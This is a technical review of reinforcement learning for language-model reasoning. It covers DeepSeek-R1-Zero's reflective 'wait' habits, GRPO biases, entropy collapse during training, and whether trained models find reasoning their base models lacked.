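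Continuing to reason is only useful if the model can distinguish a good result from a bad one. Setlur and colleagues treat exploration within one attempt as a learnable skill, and argue that learning it lets a model benefit from more thinking time. One of their test tasks was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, the expression (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Finding that expression may take many tries, but checking it takes only three operations, so a model can search for a long time and still stop when it reaches a correct answer.

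### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, made these habits famous. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model. They skipped the usual supervised training because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own tags, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the tags were used. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

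During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) later found that correct responses to 500 competition problems averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after it.

Guo and colleagues also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They called this sudden increase an "aha moment", a phrase from one of the model's responses. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment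 I can flag here" and started again. The second derivation begins with the same squaring step as the first, and the published excerpt ends before the answer, so it isn't clear that the pause helped.

Some of the growth has other explanations. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The spikes in "wait" appeared at about the same time. Liu and colleagues found responses about eight times as long, so if the word counts are per response, longer responses could also account for much of the increase.

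Liu and colleagues also identify a bias in GRPO itself. The standard formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If a wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.58/500 when the rollout has 500 tokens, and a tenth of that when it has 5,000. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, to make Dr. GRPO. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, responses still grew longer as the reward rose, but wrong ones stayed much shorter than under GRPO. The bias therefore explains part of the growth in that experiment. How much it explains in R1-Zero is uncertain, because Guo and colleagues' published formula does not include the division by length.

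R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, which a reward for the final answer does not prevent. Guo and colleagues think the mixing may have occurred because the base model learned mostly from text in those two languages. For the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, they first trained the base model on thousands of readable, conversational examples. They also added a language reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. In a separate test on a seven-billion-parameter model, language mixing gradually got worse without this reward but stayed under control with it. Mathematics scores stayed about the same with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly. Because the set of readable examples was small, AIME accuracy was only 59.0% after that stage, but the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

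### Habits the base model already had

Guo and colleagues present self-checking as emerging during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning, on the same 500 problems. It already wrote "Aha!" and "wait" in some responses, and in one it wrote that it was overthinking and should try again. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a likely source in the base model's training data, which contained a large amount of reasoning text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

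*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that models develop the ability to check and revise reasoning during pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. The researchers gave partly trained models a line of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,". The models could then recognise and correct the mistake.

How much a base model gains from reinforcement learning depends partly on whether it already checks its results and backtracks. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two three-billion-parameter models on Countdown with identical settings. Both started with similarly low scores. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already did both, reached about 60%, while Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely did either, reached about 30%.

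They then taught Llama the habits before reinforcement learning by having it imitate Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama now did as well as Qwen, even when all the solutions it imitated were wrong but contained checking and backtracking. When the researchers filled the reasoning with meaningless placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help. In the model that had learned four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

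Gandhi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful attempts. Making failed attempts less likely also moves probability to responses that the model has not yet sampled. But with four rollouts per prompt, as in their experiment, training is unlikely to reinforce a habit that the model almost never shows.

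If the habits already exist, training may mainly teach the model when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) by building hybrids of a base model and its trained counterpart. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories by the model's internal activity. For each category, they found a vector, a fixed pattern that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text, and wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the trained model's activity determines which vector to add.

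For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap on average while adding vectors at only 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches timing, while imitation teaches new ways of reasoning. However, they optimised the vectors to reproduce the trained model's next tokens, so the vectors may encode some of what that model learned besides timing, though 15 vectors are far too few to store solutions.

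### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens that matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared it with the base model on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem".

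The main tool is a rule for combining the two models. At every step, the rule compares each model's most probable next token given the text so far. If the two tokens differ, the rule adds the trained model's token to the text. Otherwise, the base model samples the next token as usual. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). Each token from the trained model also changes what the base model writes afterwards. Responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost double the base model's 3,248.

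| Condition | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Same opening, base model's own top token wherever the two differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Trained model's top token wherever the two differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Base model, "Re" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.3 | 10.8 |
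| Base model, both rules | 2.3 | 8.3 |

The word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain, presumably because it steers the base model towards text in which writers work through a problem slowly. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" added nothing further. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, more than half of the gain. Using the base model's own top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of that improvement depended on the trained model's tokens.

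Forcing the base model to write reflective words by rule made its answers worse. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the model began a new section header straight after a formula, and another forced "Re", the start of words like "Re-examining". Both cut pass@1 by more than half. A third rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the model's five most probable tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model writes "Wait" almost as often, so frequency can't be the problem. The rules insert these words whether or not the reasoning has gone wrong. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, by contrast, "Wait," always followed reasoning known to be wrong.

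Reflective words also made up a small share of the rule's replacements. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Opening words, pauses such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" made up 2.6% of the replacements that changed the text, while ordinary changes of wording made up 74.7%. They did not run the most direct test of the timing idea, which would keep only the reflective replacements and compare them with a rule that makes replacements equally often.

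With many attempts per problem, the combination did better than the trained model. Its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model is not statistically significant (the interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points), while its lead over the trained model is. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, with the trained model used 92% of the time, gave only 61.5%. The combination seems to keep more of the base model's variety than the trained model does. Sixteen of its responses had 9.7 distinct openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model. These results don't settle whether training takes a model beyond what its base could already do.

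The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts but not the same amount of computation. The combination runs two models for every token, and generating 256 responses to each problem took about 1,012 GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues use the combination to find where the gain comes from, and do not propose it as a practical way to answer questions.

### Checking, and words that look like checking

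The base model failed the ordered-pairs problem, one of the 120, in all 16 attempts, two of which ended at 118. The trained model solved it 15 times and the combination 10 times. One of the combination's correct responses first reached 51 + 67 = 118. At that point, the base model's most probable next token would have started a new section, while the trained model's was "Wait", which was followed in the text by a question about whether the two cases overlapped. The base model then wrote most of the check, which showed that only (0, 0) lay on both lines, and the response ended at 117.

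In another response, a check failed to correct a mistake. The problem concerned a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, and the response placed the diagonals along the coordinate axes for simplicity. The trained model again supplied "Wait", which was followed by a question about whether the diagonals had to lie on the axes. They don't, but the response kept the assumption and gave a wrong answer. Counting the word "wait" would score both responses the same.

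Models can also improve without writing "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 runs "wait" stayed below one use per 20,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which Venhoff and colleagues also studied, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Gandhi and colleagues saw checking become less visible. Late in training, their Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and just tried one expression after another until it found the right one.

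Reinforcement learning can remove the word "wait" from a model's responses. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After they then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and it did not write "wait" once in three million tokens. A second run with a higher length limit gave almost the same result, so pressure to write shorter responses does not explain why the word disappeared.

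A better measure of checking is whether "wait" tends to follow mistakes. Kou and colleagues took partial, correct solutions, inserted one arithmetic error into a copy of each, and had OLMo-3, an openly released seven-billion-parameter model, continue both versions. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1% of the versions with an error and 19.9% of those without, compared with 73.7% and 25.4% afterwards. The model became better at responding to errors, but it also raised more false alarms.

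A simple calculation shows how much such rates could raise accuracy. Suppose each try at a problem is right 25% of the time, and the model starts afresh whenever it writes "wait" and otherwise gives its answer. It would finish with the right answer 34% of the time with the earlier rates, after 1.7 tries on average, and 49% of the time with the later rates, after 2.6 tries. If "wait" were equally likely after right and wrong tries, accuracy would stay at 25% however often the model started again. Real errors may be harder to catch than inserted arithmetic slips, as the rhombus example shows.

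In R1-Zero, reflection was an unreliable sign of success. Liu and colleagues took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This comparison could hide a benefit of reflection if the model reflects more when an attempt is going badly.

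Keyword counts can mistake ordinary text for reflection. In one response that Liu and colleagues show, "check again" only meant trying the next number. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) therefore used GPT-4o to classify the reasoning in each response. Verification meant systematically checking intermediate results, and backtracking meant finding an error and explicitly revising the method. But language-model judges also make mistakes. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from the start and end of OLMo-3's reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. On the same sentences, one language-model judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's showed a rise.

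## Why do a model's attempts become more alike during training?

In Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiment, responses to the same problem opened in far fewer ways after reinforcement learning than before. This narrowing is common and starts early. *DAPO* reports that with ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and settled near zero. Researchers call this entropy collapse. It limits exploration because near-identical rollouts tend to be all correct or all incorrect, and the model learns nothing from such a group under GRPO.

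### Three paths to an answer

Suppose a model can attempt a problem in only three ways. Path A is correct and has probability 0.6, path B is also correct and has probability 0.1, and path C is wrong and has probability 0.3. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.7.

Each path has a raw score, or logit, which the exponential formula turns into a probability. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of path $i$ is

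$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - 0.7)$$

A training step of size 1 adds this amount to each logit. The table shows the results after one step and after ten, with the average reward recalculated at each step.

| Path | Reward | Probability at start | First change to logit | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.600 | +0.18 | 0.675 | 0.885 |
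| B | 1 | 0.100 | +0.03 | 0.097 | 0.061 |
| C | 0 | 0.300 | −0.21 | 0.228 | 0.054 |

B becomes less likely even though it is correct and its logit goes up. The first step multiplies B's weight by $e^{0.03} \approx 1.030$, but the total weight of all three paths grows by a factor of 1.065, so B's probability falls. After ten steps the model is right 95% of the time, up from 70%, while B's share of correct attempts has dropped from 14% to 6%.

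A and B earn the same reward, and their updates differ only in the factor $p_i$. This factor appears because the model samples A six times as often as B, so training reinforces A six times as much and makes it even more common. An idealised update called the natural gradient removes the factor. Under this update, B's probability would rise to 0.123 after one step.

These figures are exact for the toy case, in which every path has its own logit and the update is the average over infinitely many rollouts. Real training uses finitely many rollouts. With eight, there is a 43% chance that B doesn't appear in the group, and then nothing pushes its logit up. But a real network also uses the same parameters for every path, so reinforcing A can also help B if they share steps.

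### Which updates lower entropy

Entropy in the toy case falls from 0.90 to 0.83 after one step and to 0.44 after ten. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives a general approximation for the change at a single choice:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi,\ \pi A\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $A$ is the advantage and $\pi A$ is the change to the logit, the same $p_i(r_i - 0.7)$ as above. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when logits rise mainly for choices that were already likely. For the first step, the formula gives a fall of 0.057, but the true fall is 0.069 because a step of size 1 is rather large for this approximation.

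Nothing forces the covariance to be positive. As *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains, rewarding unlikely responses flattens the distribution instead. If B were the only correct path, one step would raise entropy from 0.90 to 0.92. The same goes for individual tokens, as Xu and colleagues' version of the formula implies:

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Lowers entropy | Raises entropy |
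| Unlikely token | Raises entropy | Lowers entropy |

Xu and colleagues call the balance between these effects entropy flow. In their GRPO runs, the updates that lower entropy clearly outweighed the others during the first 50 steps, when the collapse happened.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs and found that the covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. It calculated the covariance from the observed logit changes, so the result confirms that the arithmetic holds in real networks but doesn't show that the rewards caused those changes.

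### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, argue that a model pays for its improvement with entropy. They trained 11 models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain, according to a 2025 summary of the paper. The relation between entropy $H$ and test performance $R$ fitted the curve

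$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Once entropy reaches zero there is nothing left to spend, so the formula predicts a ceiling of $b - a$. At entropies as low as 0.25 the curve is almost a straight line, meaning that each unit of entropy buys about the same amount of performance.

Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. They therefore proposed two methods that limit updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov clips the updates on some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to the accompanying guide, verl's *Recipe* (2025), KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did after GRPO's levelled off. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 40.6% with KL-Cov and 38.6% with GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 52.2% and 45.8% respectively for a 32-billion-parameter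 model.

The fitted curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from runs that did nothing to control entropy. In those runs, entropy fell while accuracy rose, and almost any two quantities that change steadily over training will fit some smooth curve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also cites work that improved performance by directly *minimising* entropy. The 32-billion-parameter result is better support for intervening, though it doesn't establish that the extra entropy caused the improvement.

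### Clipping and rare tokens

*DAPO* attributes part of this loss of variety to clipping, which stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction. With the usual fraction of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 is rewarded only for rising to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is unrestricted because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. In the DAPO team's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

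Their remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper fraction to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero. A token with a probability of 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one round instead of 0.012, and the difference compounds. If the token reached the limit every round, it would need 16 rounds to climb to 0.5, compared with 22 under the old rule. Clip-higher kept entropy up and made the samples more diverse. When the team added its techniques one at a time, this one raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, a small part of the total improvement from 30% to 50%.

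Xu and colleagues found that tokens clipped at the upper limit tended to be ones whose updates would have raised entropy, which explains why clip-higher helps. But clipping can't be the root cause, because entropy collapsed in almost the same way when they ran GRPO with a single update per batch. In that setup, the model being trained is still the one that wrote the rollouts, so no updates are clipped.

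Their own method, OPEFO, adjusts the entropy flow directly. It estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then multiplies the updates that raise it by $1 + \lambda$ and those that lower it by $1 - \lambda$. It sets $\lambda$ for each batch so that the total increase and the total decrease cancel. For example, if the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, then $\lambda = (3-1)/(3+1) = 0.5$, and both totals become 1.5.

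On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.5% with ordinary GRPO, 50.1% with one update per batch and 52.4% with OPEFO. Using one update per batch therefore achieved two-thirds of OPEFO's gain over ordinary GRPO, even though it did nothing to prevent the collapse in entropy. This weakens the case that the collapse limits performance.

### A few tokens carry most of the learning

Average entropy hides large differences between tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B answer AIME problems and measured the entropy at more than a million token positions. Entropy was below 0.01 at half of the positions and above 0.672, about the uncertainty of a coin flip, at only 20%. Word endings and fragments of formulas were nearly certain, while "suppose", "assume", "however" and "wait" were among the most uncertain. The paper calls the uncertain ones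 forking tokens, because the reasoning can go in different directions from there.

They then varied the temperature separately for forking tokens and other tokens. Raising it for the forking tokens gave much better results than raising it for the others, which could turn the output into nonsense.

In the main experiment, they trained models with DAPO but used the reward gradient only for the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

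| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, forking tokens only | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, forking tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Discarding four-fifths of the tokens did not harm the smallest model and improved the larger ones. Training on only the discarded tokens worked much worse. Training on the selected tokens still affects the others, because every update alters parameters that the whole response depends on. The models trained on forking tokens also wrote longer responses, which may explain some of their advantage. The method did better with Llama-3.1-8B too, but accuracy was so low that Wang and colleagues find the result less convincing.

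Training mostly did not change where the model was most uncertain. In the 14-billion-parameter model, more than 86% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were the same before and after. Entropy at the most uncertain positions tended to rise, so training with clip-higher does not necessarily lead to entropy collapse.

### Does entropy measure exploration?

Entropy is a plausible sign of exploration, but it does not seem to measure whether that exploration is useful. *Reasoning with Exploration* found that self-checking and rare solutions tend to appear where entropy is high. But Yu and colleagues found no tendency for training methods that preserve more entropy to produce better models.

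Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with six methods, including GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy and the highest average accuracy. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet scored 61.0% on a standard set of 500 competition problems, compared with 63.8% for GRPO and 48.6% for the untrained model. Some of the inconsistency in the rankings is probably noise, because each method was run only once and two of the five benchmarks have 30 problems scored on one answer each, so a single problem changes the score on those benchmarks by 3.3 points.

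A stronger objection is that average entropy can fall just because the model fails less often. Failed rollouts had higher entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models, and this held when Yu and colleagues compared successes and failures on the same questions, although for the two GTPO models the difference could be due to chance. If successful rollouts have an entropy of 0.2 and failed ones 0.5, raising the success rate from 40% to 80% lowers the average from 0.38 to 0.26, a drop of almost a third, even though neither kind has become less varied.

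Yu and colleagues also sorted the valid correct solutions by their core strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which gives less weight to rarely used ones. Every method reduced this number, but the trained models kept between 84% and 99.9% of it. GTPO kept the least at both sizes (84% and 86%) and solved the fewest problems in 64 tries. Still, it lost only about 15% of its strategies while losing nearly all of its entropy. This can happen partly because entropy is usually reported as an average per token. An average of 0.01 over a 500-token response adds up to 5, equivalent to choosing among about 150 equally likely responses.

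Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, raise a different problem. At any point, a model may be uncertain about whether to write a connecting word or get on with the content, about which connecting word to use, or about the content itself. They call connectives and formatting the scaffold, and split the entropy exactly:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{scaffold}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

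where $s$ is the probability that the next token belongs to the scaffold and $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether it will. Imagine a position where the model is equally likely to write one of four connectives or the number 12. If the connectives are equally likely among themselves, the entropy is 0.69 + 0.69 + 0 = 1.39. At another position the model is torn between three different numbers, and the entropy is 1.10. Ranked by entropy, the first position is the bigger fork, although the content there is already settled.

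They measured how often this matters, counting 71 connectives plus formatting tokens as the scaffold. In Qwen2.5's general-purpose, coding and instruction-tuned models, the scaffold made up 19–24% of the positions that a top-20% rule would select. In models trained on mathematics or on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the share was 26–41%. All these models had three billion parameters or fewer.

The choice between connectives such as "however" and "so" can still affect what the model writes next. In one model trained on R1's reasoning, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content word after it, compared with about 0.69 nats for a fair coin flip. High entropy at a connective may therefore mean that the model is choosing between strategies, or only between ways of joining two sentences.

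### Where in a solution the narrowing happens

Neither study could list every valid solution to a problem, so both could count only the strategies that appeared in samples. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoided this limitation by using Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle for which a program can find every solution. It grouped the solutions by "entrance", meaning the first number and the first operation. For example, a solution that makes 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 can begin with "4 ×", "7 ×", "5 −" or "9 −".

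In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and drew 320 responses to each of 150 new problems at several checkpoints. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared in the samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The share also roughly halved, from 56.4% to 28.6%, on 58 problems that the model could solve at both checkpoints, so the decline wasn't just due to harder problems dropping out. Before training, the model rarely produced output in the required format and found only 9.7% of solutions, so training widened its range before narrowing it. A separate GRPO run showed a similar decline.

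Zhou and Li measured the probability the model assigned to each part of valid solutions to find where it was losing them. Between training steps 25 and 275, the typical probability per token fell by a factor of 90 for tokens before the first operation, but only by a factor of 1.3 for tokens after it.

The researchers also supplied the entrance, for example by writing "Let me try: 4 *", and had the model complete the solution. At step 275, the model completed a solution from the supplied entrance 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose the entrance itself. The rate with a supplied entrance had been 11.3% at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing solutions that it was starting less and less often. The model had used 28 entrances at step 50 that it never used in 320 samples at step 275. When given these entrances, it succeeded 52.9% of the time.

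This is expected from the three-path calculation, because training lowers the chance of choosing B without making the model worse at carrying B out. The effect is probably clearest in Countdown, where only six to ten tokens of calculation follow the entrance. In ordinary mathematics problems hundreds of tokens may follow, and Zhou and Li found that carrying out the solution became a second obstacle there.

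In one example from ordinary mathematics, a man bakes twice as many cookies as last year plus 15 extra, drops 5 and has 110 left. Last year's number can be found by working backwards from 110, or by calling it $x$ and solving an equation. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct responses. Afterwards, it set up the equation in 53 of its 64 responses and never worked backwards.

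Training doesn't always make a model's attempts more alike. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the same training reduced the entropy of the first calculation by 30% in one model family. In OLMo-3, this entropy was 1.19 after supervised training, 1.27 after preference training and 1.14 after RLVR, while pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3%. The two model families differ in too many ways to tell which part of the training caused the difference.

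### Why an entropy bonus often adds only wording

The classic response to falling entropy is to add a bonus for randomness at every token. In a long solution, this mostly rewards small random changes in tokens rather than different methods. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains one point where the model chooses between two methods. Making the two methods equally likely adds at most 0.69 nats to the response's total entropy. Giving each of the 1,000 tokens a 0.01% chance of being replaced by some other token adds about 1.0 nats, which produces a larger bonus even though the method stays the same.

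The reward for correct answers makes the imbalance worse. If the second method fails more often, the reward pushes the model away from it, counteracting the bonus. Writing "thus" instead of "so" usually doesn't lower the reward. The bonus therefore tends to raise entropy where the choice of word has little effect on the answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *PAEC* that the bonus can shift probability to very unlikely tokens, which in a formula may be mistakes.

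Xu and colleagues tested a uniform bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 45.5% for ordinary GRPO. But after about 400 steps, entropy grew out of control and responses became much longer. The model also solved fewer problems in 32 tries than with GRPO on all four benchmarks they checked. On AIME 2024, it solved 50.1% with the bonus and 59.8% with GRPO. These figures need some caution because the paper also reports a lower pass@16 than pass@8 for the bonus, which is impossible with a single set of samples. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes similar swings in a search agent, whose entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version and grew rapidly in the next two.

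Papamichalis and Ruane compared a bonus on all entropy with a bonus on content entropy alone, using a model with half a billion parameters. Neither changed pass@8 reliably. The model solved so few problems that most groups of attempts contained no successes to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about larger models. No one in these studies counted strategies with and without a uniform bonus, which would be the direct test.

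Yang and colleagues instead apply the bonus mainly where the model's top two candidate tokens have similar probabilities, and ignore very unlikely tokens. They also add a penalty when entropy at those positions falls too low. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy by majority vote over several answers averaged 41.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for GRPO. It fell to 38.3% when they removed the selection of positions. Choosing where to add randomness evidently helped, but majority voting favors answers that agree, so the gain isn't evidence that the model tried more methods.

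## Does self-exploration find reasoning that the base model did not have?

Reinforcement learning helps a model solve more problems on the first try while making its attempts more alike. One explanation is sharpening, in which training makes solutions that the base model could already produce more likely. If that is all training does, sampling the base model more times could find the same solutions. Training may instead develop methods that the base model would practically never have used.

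### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, using pass@k with $k$ as high as 1,024. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$.

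One training run can produce both results. Suppose the base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, the model solves six of them 80% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 48%. But with 18 tries per problem, the base model's expected score is 60.3%, while the trained model can't exceed 60% with any number of tries.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved more of the Minerva problems nearly every time, but the number it never solved also rose. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problem that the base model couldn't. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped only slightly. Lower entropy was only part of the cause, since the trained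 model still trailed the base model when its temperature was set to match the base model's entropy. In contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its own base model at every $k$ they tested.

They also checked whether the trained model's reasoning looked unusual to the base model by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most predictable responses. This is weak evidence that the base model would have found the same solutions, because perplexity averages over tokens and can stay low even when one decisive step is very unlikely. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 under the base model, has a perplexity of 1.053. If one token, the choice of method, has a probability of one in a million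 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.067, although the whole response is now almost a million times less likely.

The base model doesn't always score higher than the trained model at large $k$. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiment, the two scored almost the same at pass@256. But even a tie would mean training had added little to the range of problems the model can solve.

### How training loses problems it could solve

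*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calls the crossing of the two curves pass@k inversion and traces it to "boundary" problems, which the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and make the model more likely to use its usual approach, so the rare solution can disappear before training ever reinforces it.

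Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and sampled 256 responses per test problem. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. The decline was much clearer on 3,000 other problems, which Zhou had sorted by the base model's success rate. Pass@256 fell by 39 points on the boundary problems.

To test the explanation, Zhou replaced the usual GRPO update with a KL penalty on prompts that the base model failed in all eight attempts. The penalty kept the model close to the base model. Pass@256 on the boundary problems then stayed about level, and on the test set it reached 73.0%, higher than the base model's. Pass@1 also improved, to 29.0%. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to cause inversion. However, the method preserved rare solutions that the base model already had, and it made almost no difference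 on problems the base model could not solve.

The paper's counts of lost problems are inconsistent. It reports that ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but gives a total of only 201 for all problems. The percentages are more useful, though they come from a single model family.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A high pass@k may also partly reflect lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would hit the right answer on about 64% of problems. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers vary widely is more likely to guess correctly by luck than one that repeats the same mistake. Because training makes attempts more alike, the base model could score higher on pass@k without reasoning better.

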